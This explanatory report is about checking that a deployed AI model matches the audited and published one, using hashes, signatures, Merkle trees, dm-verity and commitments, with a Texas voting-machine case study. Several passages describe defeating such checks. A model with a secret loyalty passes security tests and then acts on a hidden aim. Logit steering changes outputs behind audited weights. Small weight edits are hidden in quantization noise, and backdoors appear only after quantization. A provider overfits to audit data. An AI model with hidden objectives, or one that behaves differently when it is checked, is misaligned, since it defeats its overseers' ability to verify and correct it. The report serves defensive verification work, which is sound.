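# Verifying that a deployed AI model is the one that was audited and published

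## What has to match, and why would it matter if it did not?

Verifying a deployed AI model means showing that the model answering users is the one that auditors examined and that its maker described publicly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of an advanced AI company as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors' findings concern the model and settings they saw at the time. Afterwards the company may change the settings, release a new version, or let other firms run the model on their own machines, and a customer using the model over the internet sees only the text it returns.

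### The serving configuration

The core of a large language model is its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Its answers also depend on the number format in which a company stores the weights. Rounding them to fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory and computing time but slightly changes the answers. Adapters (small add-on sets of weights) adjust the model's behaviour, as does the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's message. Sampling rules determine how the software picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from the probabilities the model computes. Filters block some requests and answers, and the server software connects these parts. The weights and all these other parts together are called the serving configuration.

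Researchers differ on how much has to match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking answers against a trusted copy of a model, uses a short specification: architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings, and the seed for the random-number generator. Brundage and colleagues include far more, such as the tools a model can use, its memory, the databases it draws on, the thresholds at which monitoring reacts, and the rules that route users to one version or another. They warn that relaxing one filter threshold, or changing the routing for some users at some times of day, can materially alter how easily people can misuse a system. A longer list covers more of what affects behaviour, but a match is harder to establish because the list includes parts that companies change constantly.

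Three comparisons decide whether an audit bears on the system that a person is using:

- Audited against published. The auditors may have examined an early checkpoint or a test set-up that differs from the release. Brundage and colleagues class this among "abstraction errors": an audit treats a staging configuration as a stand-in for the real system, and nobody establishes that the two agree.
- Published against running. A hosting firm can advertise a well-known model and run a compressed copy of it.
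- Running today against running last month. Even a perfect match on launch day decays, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

Substitution occurs when an organisation runs something other than the audited version while presenting it as that version, whether on purpose or by mistake. Ruling out substitution shows only that the deployed model is the audited one. If the auditors missed a dangerous ability, the deployed model has it too.

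### The parties, and two basic tools

The provider makes the model. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2. The operator runs the machines that host the model. A cloud firm that downloads Kimi K2 and sells access to it is an operator, and Anthropic is both provider and operator when it serves its Claude models directly to customers. An auditor examines the model and reports on it, for instance on whether it can help with cyberattacks. The verifier checks which model is running, as a ministry's security office might do before trusting the assistant on its servers. One organisation can be both auditor and verifier, but auditing requires expertise in how models behave, while verifying requires evidence from machines that the verifier usually does not control.

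Most of that evidence relies on two tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file by a standard method, and altering any part of the file changes it. If an auditor records the hash of a weights file in March and the file on the server gives a different hash in June, the file has changed. A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file or its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. If Moonshot AI signed the hash of a release, a cloud firm could confirm that its download was the one Moonshot AI had approved.

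Some signature schemes may be less secure than was believed until a few days ago. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company has published details, but both consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, has told the owners of national security systems to move to such methods faster. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of the common signature schemes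 P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He recommends replacing them with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA, with RSA at 3,072 bits or the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps.

This is one expert's reading, quickly written, but it matters here because anyone who can forge a provider's signature can pass off a substitute as the approved release. The suspect algorithms that Valsorda quotes from the advisory are for signatures and key exchange, and none is a hash function. The list therefore gives no reason to doubt a direct comparison of two hashes, as long as the verifier got the approved hash from a source that does not depend on a weak signature.

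### Who might swap a model

The most ordinary motive for deploying a different model from the audited one is to save money. Storing weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, and an operator who quietly makes that change can go on charging for the full model. A mismatch could also come from an intruder. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies, and that an adversary who can tamper with the files a company deploys may make its public safeguards irrelevant. Staff can also deploy the wrong file or setting by mistake.

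The gravest case is an official or executive who wants a more compliant system than the one that passed review. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work it out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that can replace those people would remove the constraint. The authors identify three risk factors:

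- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone.
- Someone could build in a secret loyalty, so that a military system passes its security tests and acts on a hidden aim after deployment.
- A few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Leaders with no plan for a coup could still begin deploying AI systems that obey them. The authors argue that such systems serve a head of state's immediate goals, and that competition between countries gives a reason to hurry. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, military officials buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a popular president demands government systems that put presidential directives first and include only minimal legal checks. The argument depends on AI surpassing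 top human experts in the relevant fields, which the authors thought in April 2025 was plausible within five or ten years.

Several of their remedies work only if someone knows which model is running. They want providers to write model specs, documents that describe how a system should behave and guide its training, and to include rules against helping a coup. A spec gives little protection if a ministry shows it to parliament but runs a model that was trained differently. They want independent auditors to search models for hidden objectives, but auditors can search only the models they receive. They also want tight control over versions without safeguards, which requires someone to be able to tell those versions from the approved one.

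One proposal is that developers take a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training, for example by hashing the weights, save it in multiple safe places, and regularly check that the model still matches it. Keeping several copies makes sense because the proposal is mainly meant to guard against senior insiders, and an executive who controlled the only copy could replace the model and the fingerprint together. The check would not detect a loyalty that someone trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken, so auditors also need access to the training data and code. A hash of the weights also would not detect a change to the system prompt.

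Other remedies would help even if nobody could inspect a model's weights to confirm that it is the one that was audited. Militaries could buy AI from several providers, and they could split command so that no one person directs enough systems to stage a coup.

A leader strong enough to swap the model could also abolish the check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that this could happen to many of their measures, but argue that a measure becomes harder to abolish once it is established and well justified, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. They also expect measures that hardly slow down the work to last longest. Regular hashing should be one of these, though on a classified network it would still be unclear who gets to see the result.

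### Mismatches that nobody intended

Nobody has documented a coup carried out by swapping a model, but accidental mismatches are well documented. The best-known one involves Anthropic serving its own model, Claude. In August and early September 2025, users reported degraded or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the causes. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, which created more places where something could go wrong.

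Karvonen and colleagues list symptoms that include Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code. They write that, for weeks, one fault systematically prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and closed the case on 17 September.

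Anthropic denied deliberately reducing quality to save resources. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes its statement: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nothing in the record contradicts this, but customers had to take it on trust, because a bug and a secret attempt to save resources can look much the same from outside.

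In a later episode, the causes lay outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding tool in March and April 2026 to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

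According to Anthropic, the API (the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model) and the servers behind it were unaffected throughout. A hash of the weights would presumably have matched for all seven weeks, even though users were getting a noticeably worse product. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

Deployments differ more when the provider and the operator are different companies. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many firms sell access to them. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors of Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation. The measure was coarse because it compared statistics about tool calls, which are a model's requests for another program to do something, such as run a search. The result shows that services sold under the same name behaved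 quite differently, but not that 30% or 40% of the answers were wrong.

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also describes performance as inconsistent across vendors and hard for customers to check, and it offers a public test to address this. The company released a successor to the test with its later model K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to misused decoding parameters (the sampling rules). The company then enforced fixed values on its own API. Subtler differences between its service and those of third parties remained, and it called them "widespread" after testing various infrastructure providers. The new test suite includes long mathematical problems because short benchmarks can hide the damage that quantization does. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs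 each.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* offers a small example of how such a gap arises. An engineer set out to reproduce the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot AI's own service on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. For best compatibility the post recommends copies of Kimi K2 whose chat template, the pattern that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, dates from after a particular update. Two vendors could thus hold identical weights and still differ because one had an old template.

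Moonshot AI describes the problem as one of "engineering implementation deviations" and accuses nobody of cheating. That is probably fair in most cases, but when honest mistakes are common, a dishonest vendor can more easily pass off deliberate changes as mistakes.

### How much checking an audit includes

Auditors have only begun to treat checking that the deployed model matches the audited one as part of their job. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels differ sharply in how they handle the question of which model is running. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026.

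| Level | Length of engagement | Check on what is running | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | None specified; auditors rely heavily on the company's statements | Achievable at the time | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Statistical signatures of the audited model, compared with the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
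| AAL-3, high | Several years | Continuous automated monitoring of deployments and of drift in behaviour | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, inspection of weights and deployment settings | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The authors are very uncertain about the costs, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. At the time of writing, they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

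Matching is therefore first checked at AAL-2, where auditors use statistical tests of a model's behaviour to rule out some kinds of configuration drift. They assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. This approach suits errors such as wrong templates and misrouted requests, but not the official with a secretly retrained model, or an operator who knows which requests come from the auditors and treats them better than the rest.

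AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, but it still assumes that the monitoring equipment works as intended. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded cheat. It relies on hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, and adds unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample chips for signs of tampering. It is intended for uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

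Even there, they say that wholly new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in long-used, well-studied cryptographic algorithms would escape detection. Eleven months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found flaws that roughly fit that description.

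## How is a model given an identity that can be checked?

Firms that sell access to Kimi K2 use the same name for services that behave differently, so a product name does little to help a verifier identify a model. A verifier can use the model's hash instead, which is routine to compute. The harder problems are deciding which settings the hash should cover besides the weights, handling versions that differ only trivially, and publishing a fingerprint of weights that a company keeps secret.

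### From a folder of files to one value

A released model is a folder that contains mostly weights, usually split across many large files, along with small files such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The simplest way to record the folder's exact contents is to list every file name with the file's hash. The publisher can then sign this list to make a manifest.

Checking any part of a file against a hash of the whole file requires reading all of it. Servers read weights from disk in small pieces, and ideally they would check each piece as it arrives, which a Merkle tree makes possible. Software splits the data into blocks and hashes each block, then groups the hashes and hashes each group, repeating this until one hash, the root, is left. Every hash depends on everything below it, so changing one weight changes the root.

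Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside secure hardware, gives the example of 140 GB of weights split into 4 KB blocks, each with a 32-byte hash. If 140 GB means 140 billion bytes and 4 KB means 4,096 bytes, there are 34,179,688 blocks, and their hashes take up about 1.09 GB. Each node of the hash tree is also 4,096 bytes, so it holds 128 hashes, and each layer has about 1/128 as many nodes as the layer below it.

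| Layer | Blocks or nodes of 4 KB | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 | 70 KB |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 | 4 KB |
| Root | one hash | 32 bytes |

Three levels would cover only about 2.1 million (128³) blocks, while four cover 268 million. The tree is 0.79% of the size of the weights, which agrees with the roughly 0.8% that Tinfoil measured on real models.

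The tree covers a disk image, so two people who packed the same files in different orders would get different roots. Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, packs the files the same way every time. It starts from one exact version of a model on Hugging Face, the main website for open models, and checks the files against the site's checksums. It then arranges the folder in a standard way and builds a read-only image before computing the root. Anyone can repeat these steps for an open model and compare the roots.

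### Checking a block as the server reads it

A published root does not stop a server from loading the wrong weights. On Linux, a part of the kernel called dm-verity can do so, and according to Tinfoil, Android phones have used it since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes the method, which works like this for the 140 GB model:

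1. The server software asks for a block of weights. The kernel fetches the block and hashes it.
2. The kernel compares the result with the hash stored for that block in level 1.
3. It hashes the level 1 node that contains the stored hash and compares the result with the entry in level 2. It does the same for levels 2 and 3.
4. It hashes the single node at level 4 and compares the result with the root. If any comparison fails, the read fails, and the server software gets an error instead of the data.

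Checking one block thus takes five hashes over 20 KB of data, or fewer when the kernel still has the upper nodes in memory. The server software needs no changes. The check slows the loading of the weights but not the answers, because the weights are already in the graphics chips' memory when the model answers. For the same reason, dm-verity does not protect against someone who can alter that memory.

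The method works only if the root comes from somewhere the verifier trusts. Tinfoil places it among the start-up parameters that the secure hardware measures. The kernel can also require a valid signature on the root before it opens the disk. The verifier also needs to know which options are in use. One logs damaged blocks but lets the server read them anyway. Another checks each block only the first time the server reads it, so it misses changes that someone makes to the disk while the machine is running.

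### What a signature adds

A root or a list of hashes identifies files but does not show who approved them. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, with a hash for each file and one signature over the whole list. The signature is detached, or stored in a separate file, so publishers do not have to repackage the model. That file holds both the manifest and its signature in a standard envelope, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

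Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a certificate they issued themselves or a bare key. They can also use Sigstore, a signing service that ties the signature to the signer's online account, so nobody has to look after a long-lived key. The hashes in the manifest do not depend on the signature scheme, so a publisher worried about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December could presumably sign the same manifest again with a stronger scheme.

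NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The security firm HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, names Google's Kaggle among the sites adopting it. To verify an NVIDIA model, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command. In NVIDIA's instructions, all three come from its catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace them together, though a user who already had the certificate would notice.

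A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key approved exactly these files, but not that the files are safe. HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid signature. A signature also doesn't show what a server is running. Tinfoil points out that a malicious operator could alter the disk after the signature check, so Tinfoil checks every read. An operator could also run last year's release and show its signature, which would still be valid.

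### What the identity must cover besides weights

A signed release covers the files that the publisher shipped. The operator then adds settings of its own, so the verifier needs a hash or some other fixed record of every part of the serving configuration:

- **Tokenizer.** A different tokenizer gives the model different input for the same text.
- **Chat template.** Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite work on backdoors that sit in the template and leave the weights untouched.
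- **Adapters.** *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes one digest for the base model and its adapter together, so that nobody can exchange the adapter alone.
- **System prompt.** Even a small edit counts, as with the line that Anthropic added in April 2026.
- **Steering.** Software can shift the model's internal activations, or raise and lower the scores of particular tokens, while the model is answering.
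- **Sampling rules.** These include any fixed limits on which tokens the software may pick.
- **Filters.** The record has to include their thresholds.
- **Server code.** This includes the compiler.

Steering shows most clearly why a matching hash of the weights is not enough. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that an operator could keep the audited weights and still give users the word choices of another model. Suppose the model gives the next token *w* a probability P(*w*), and the operator would prefer Q(*w*). Before sampling, the software adds log(Q(*w*)/P(*w*)) to each token's score. This multiplies P(*w*) by Q(*w*)/P(*w*), which leaves exactly Q(*w*). The method works as long as Q gives zero probability to any token that the model treats as impossible. Camargo describes this as a possibility and offers no evidence that any large provider does it.

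Camargo's remedy is a signed record with a separate hash for each part:

R = Sign(H(model), H(inference policy), H(sampler), H(code), t)

Here H is a hash function, the inference policy covers steering and filters, the code is the serving software as measured by secure hardware, and t is a time or period. Separate hashes let a verifier see, for example, that the sampler changed while the weights stayed the same. The identity includes t because the same named version can behave differently on different dates.

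The record has no separate entry for the system prompt or the databases a system retrieves text from. Camargo also sketches a deployment manifest, which includes both but omits the code and the time. A full identity would combine the record and the manifest, and the model's hash would have to cover the tokenizer, template and adapters. Camargo has not built such a system, and points out that a verified policy can still be unfair.

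The prototype in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses one published value, the model_id, to fix the weights in the exact number format that the provider deploys, together with the tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The model_id does not fix the server code, because a mathematical proof checks the computation. Filters that are separate models need their own model_id. The prototype stores the parts that change often apart from the weights, so a new system prompt does not require a new commitment to the weights. However, it does require repeating a setup proof that is otherwise needed only once, which took about an hour on a consumer graphics card for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. With larger models, this could become a serious burden for companies that change prompts every week.

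### Why equal hashes are too strict a test

A hash doesn't show how much two files differ. Quantizing the weights, or converting them for another company's chips, changes every hash, even if the answers barely change. Splitting the same weights across ten files instead of twenty changes the manifest without changing any answers. Liu and Tsai found files with identical numbers but different bytes, because two types of processor had stored blocks of zeros differently.

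Liu and Tsai's tests show that it is risky for a verifier to accept any file that is close enough to the audited one. They studied GGUF, a popular file format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. When two machines quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 4 bits without any tampering, 0.22% of the weights came out slightly different. A verifier that does not know how a file was made must tolerate that much variation. In their tests, an attacker could hide up to about two million small edits among such differences, as long as the edits were spread evenly. They also altered the numbers for a single token, by amounts too small to show up in any of their three statistics, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

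That leaves two remedies. The first is for the provider or auditor to approve each variant and add its hash to a list of accepted values. This works for any method of conversion and gives the auditor a reason to test each file. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized models in public registries that do not work, so these tests are useful. They also offer some protection against a known attack in which a model behaves well at full precision and maliciously after quantization. The drawback is the amount of work, since a model that runs on three kinds of chip in two number formats has six variants, and every new release adds six more. If a third party made the conversion, its signature shows who made the file but is not reliable evidence that the file came from the audited weights.

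To deal with that last problem, whoever converts the model signs a manifest of everything used in the conversion: the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the software environment, and parts such as the tokenizer. Anyone with the same inputs can repeat the conversion, compare hashes, and put the result in a public log.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded enough to meet their standard for repeating the conversion to GGUF. The format has no field for the software environment, and only 19 of the descriptions named the release of the conversion program. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. One file matched when they used only the published description. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven matched bit for bit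 on x86 processors, the usual type in PCs and servers, and five matched on Arm processors.

One missing setting was the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model. The other was whether the compiler could merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The quantization program searches for the best scale for each small group of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can make it choose a different scale, which changes the stored numbers. Switching off merging made the files from x86 and Arm machines identical for all four formats tested with one release of the program. It had no detectable effect on how well the model predicted text. As of September 2026, the program did not switch off merging by default.

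Many quantized models are built using calibration statistics, which show which weights matter most and can be hard to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, and using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. The publisher must therefore supply the original statistics and include their hash.

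The tests covered conversion on ordinary processors, but methods that run on graphics chips may not give repeatable results. For those methods, secure hardware could perform the conversion and sign a statement of what it did. Repeating a conversion also requires the source weights, which for a closed model only the provider and perhaps the auditor have. The repeated conversion reproduces any flaw in the source, including a backdoor designed to appear after quantization. A verifier can use the conversion record to show that a file was converted from the audited weights, but someone still has to test how the converted model behaves.

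### Committing to weights that stay secret

Outsiders cannot compute the hash of a closed model, but an auditor with access to the weights can confirm that they match a published hash, and later checks can refer to that hash. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed that providers publish a hash of their private weights along with evaluation results, and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the results came from those weights. A user could later challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash.

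Cryptographers expect such a commitment to be binding and hiding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines binding to mean that the provider cannot later present different weights as the ones it committed to, and hiding to mean that the commitment leaks nothing about the weights. A plain hash is binding if the hash function is good, because finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible, but it may not be hiding. Lecture notes from Stanford University say that a plain hash is not a commitment, since the input may be too easy to guess. Someone who suspects a certain input can hash it and see whether the result matches. For example, a filter threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly.

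A plain hash of the weights can therefore serve as a commitment only under certain conditions:

- Nobody can guess the weights. Billions of numbers from a private training run meet this condition. An unmodified open model sold under another name does not, because anyone can hash all the well-known open models and look for a match. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart (2013), in *DupLESS*, describe a related weakness in cloud storage: if the encryption key depends only on the file, an attacker can recover files that belong to a known set.
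- The provider publishes one hash for everything and keeps the hashes of small parts private. As *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out, a row of quantized weights has a small range of values, so an auditor who suspects a particular row could confirm the guess. If a company retrained only some layers of an open model, a public bottom layer of the Merkle tree would also reveal which blocks it had left alone.
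- The provider does not mind that identical weights always give the same hash. Outsiders can then tell that two services share a model, or that nothing has changed for a month. A verifier may want exactly that.

Short secrets such as prompts and settings rarely meet the first condition. A hash hides a private value only if nobody can guess that value, although *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* claims that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them.

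The usual solution is to hash the secret together with a long random number, often called a salt, which the provider also keeps secret. The commitment is then c = H(m, r), where m is the weights or settings and r is the salt. Even someone who guesses m correctly cannot confirm it without r. The auditor receives m and r, recomputes c and compares it with the published value. Song's model_id uses 256-bit salts this way. dm-verity also salts its hashes, but its salt does not give this protection if the verifier can read it in the start-up parameters.

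*zkLLMPoT* uses a different method, the Pedersen commitment, which replaces the hash with arithmetic on an elliptic curve. For each row of weights the provider computes

C = m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + mₙgₙ + ρh

where the m are the weights, the g and h are fixed public points on the curve, and ρ is a fresh random number. Because ρ is random, C is equally likely to be any point whatever the weights are, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it. Binding is weaker, since it rests on the difficulty of a problem called the discrete logarithm on that curve. If researchers found a way to solve it, a provider could commit to one model and later present another. Nobody has said whether the weaknesses disclosed in December affect this curve. A commitment built from hashes does not depend on that problem.

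Repeated proofs can also expose a model's weights. Some proof systems check a committed model by revealing a few entries from an encoded copy of the weights each time. Song shows that after enough proofs, anyone could reconstruct a row from the revealed entries. *FlashProve-Next* avoids this by hiding the entries inside the proof.

A commitment also gives less assurance if the provider saw the test data before making it. Luck and colleagues consider a provider who picks training data to suit the test data. In one of their attacks, the model scored over 99% on the audit's data and under 30% on new data of the same kind, even though every cryptographic step was valid. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly open to such attacks. They propose that the auditor use test data that is independent of the model and its training data, which in practice means drawing new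 data after the provider has committed.

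## What happened when voting machines were checked by hash?

American election officials have used hashes to check voting machines for years, and detailed public records from Texas show how the checks can go wrong. The checks are meant to catch a vendor installing a different version of the software from the one a laboratory approved. In 2003, the voting machine maker Diebold Election Systems turned out to have installed uncertified software in four California counties, according to Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem*, by the journalist Kim Zetter. Since 2005, federal guidelines have required manufacturers to give officials a reliable way to confirm that a machine contains only the certified software.

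### From the laboratory to the county office

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002 to write standards for voting systems and to have independent laboratories test systems against them. An approved version reaches the polling place in four steps:

1. The commission accredits a laboratory, normally after the standards institute NIST has reviewed its competence.
2. The laboratory tests the voting system and compiles its software in a controlled procedure known as a trusted build.
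3. The laboratory hashes the resulting files, and the commission keeps the hashes along with the software. Officials call these reference values trusted hashes or golden hashes.
4. State or county staff hash the software on their own machines and compare the results with the golden hashes.

The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) sets strict independence rules for laboratories. Employees who test a system may not own a stake in its manufacturer or in a direct competitor, and a spouse's stake counts as their own. A laboratory may not test a system it helped to develop. Manufacturers hire the laboratories directly, which the commission does not treat as a conflict of interest. The commission could waive the independence rules until March 2026, when it abolished waivers, according to its *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*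 (2026).

The trusted build links the source code that the laboratory reviewed to the files on a machine. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* sets out the steps. The laboratory reviews the source code and hashes every module. It wipes a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, and hashes that set-up. After confirming that the source code and the set-up have not changed, it compiles the code and hashes the resulting programs and the installation disks. The manufacturer may watch, but the laboratory controls the computer. The laboratory then installs the programs on the system under test and hashes every voting-system file on each device. The manufacturer must also supply tools that officials can use to check their machines later, and the laboratory must test that those tools work.

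Much of this is voluntary. Manufacturers decide whether to submit a system, but those that do must follow the rules, and any change the Election Assistance Commission has not authorised voids the certificate. States decide whether to require certification, and the commission notes that many have laws requiring some level of compliance. The federal programme helps counties with the fourth step but does not require them to carry it out. Zero Day found in 2021 that most jurisdictions did not check hashes before and after each election. Texas has since made a hash check compulsory before every election, partly because of what its examiners found in 2020.

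### A match with nothing to compare

In August 2020 Texas examined EVS 6.1.1.0, election software made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US manufacturer of voting machines. Brian Mechler, an engineering scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and one of the state's technical examiners, reported several faults in the company's procedure for checking hashes (Mechler 2020, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*).

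To check a ballot scanner, the user copied its software to one USB drive and put the company's scripts and the file of trusted hashes on another. A separate computer then hashed the copied software and compared the results with the trusted hashes. When Mechler forgot to add the file of trusted hashes, the script had nothing to compare against, but it still printed a message that the scanner's software matched the trusted file.

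The script compared files with diff, a common program that lists differences on one output channel and prints error messages on another. The script read only the first channel. When the trusted file was missing, diff printed an error message but listed no differences, and the script treated the empty list as a match. Diff also returns a number when it finishes: 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. Checking this number would have caught the mistake. The same fault affected the scripts for all six product lines that Mechler listed, which included scanners and ballot-marking devices (touchscreen machines that print a voter's choices on paper).

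Diff's error message appeared on the screen one line above the false result, so an alert user could have noticed it. However, the company's instructions told users to look for the message announcing a match. Mechler wrote that the script should have checked that both files existed and failed "loudly" if either was missing.

Another fault concerned the election management system, the office computers on which staff set up elections and add up the results. ES&S told users to hash the software immediately after installation and to treat those hashes as the "golden" reference for later checks. Those checks could show that nobody had altered the software since then, but not that it was the certified version. If a technician had installed the wrong version, or a tampered one, every later check would still have passed.

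Mechler also learned that ES&S staff had been performing the hash check for customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best. He still recommended certification. The state had obtained its copy of the software directly from the test laboratory, and the system counted and reported the votes correctly in a mock election. The faults were in the checking procedure, and he thought counties could make up for them by doing the check themselves, with one person performing each step and another watching. He warned that he would not recommend any future ES&S release unless the company made the procedure substantially easier, more reliable and traceable to the commission's hashes. Texas certified the system in January 2021.

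### The file that was supposed to differ

Texas examined another version, EVS 6.0.3.0, at the same time, and the hash check correctly found a mismatch. WhoWhatWhy's *Election Assistance Commission Investigated ES&S Voting Systems* gives the fullest account, based on emails and reports released by the Texas secretary of state. Its writer belongs to a group that campaigns for hand-marked ballots, but quotes the documents at length.

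ES&S had two ways of updating its ExpressVote ballot-marking machines. A full installation produced software that matched the certified hashes. A quicker update from a USB stick left one file that did not match, an image called sysload.bmp. ES&S said the image displayed a copyright date when the machine started, and the quick update did not replace it. Because the company expected this mismatch, it told Texas that the result counted as a match.

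Officials objected that a county would have only the company's word for this. If staff knew that one file always failed, they would ignore the failure even after someone had tampered with the file. Mechler compared this to a bank robber knowing which teller's camera is broken. He also pointed out that attackers can use image files to exploit a system.

The company first said in the correspondence that no machines in use had the mismatch, then acknowledged that some did. A company representative said the test laboratory knew of the quick method and accepted the mismatch. But according to a draft letter from the commission's executive director, both laboratories involved denied reviewing the method. The commission found that the problem might extend to 17 other states and Washington, DC. It listed about 12,000 machines, not counting 3,501 in Maryland that it thought were probably unaffected.

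In October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election, two laboratories analysed the quick method, and the commission approved it as a minor change. One laboratory's reports also gave the proper remedy for a failed hash check, which was that staff should compare the image file's own hash with a list of acceptable values and do a full installation if it was not there. Staff would then have a reference value for the image file and would not have to ignore a failure. The commission forwarded the reports to the states, but its covering email did not mention this instruction, and the released documents do not show that anyone told counties to follow it. In Texas, ES&S did full installations in the counties it had identified as affected.

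Some of the campaigners' conclusions about these events go further than the documents support. WhoWhatWhy found no evidence that anyone had used the faults to rig an election. Appel and Greenhalgh wrote in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that ES&S insisted on running the check itself and would otherwise void the warranty. The contract clause they relied on does void the warranty if a customer declines the company's "installation and acceptance testing services", but it does not mention hashes. ES&S told Zero Day that customers had always performed the hash check and that its technicians used a different comparison, which it did not describe. But Mechler reported that the company had disclosed the practice during the examination, and the emails WhoWhatWhy obtained are consistent with his account.

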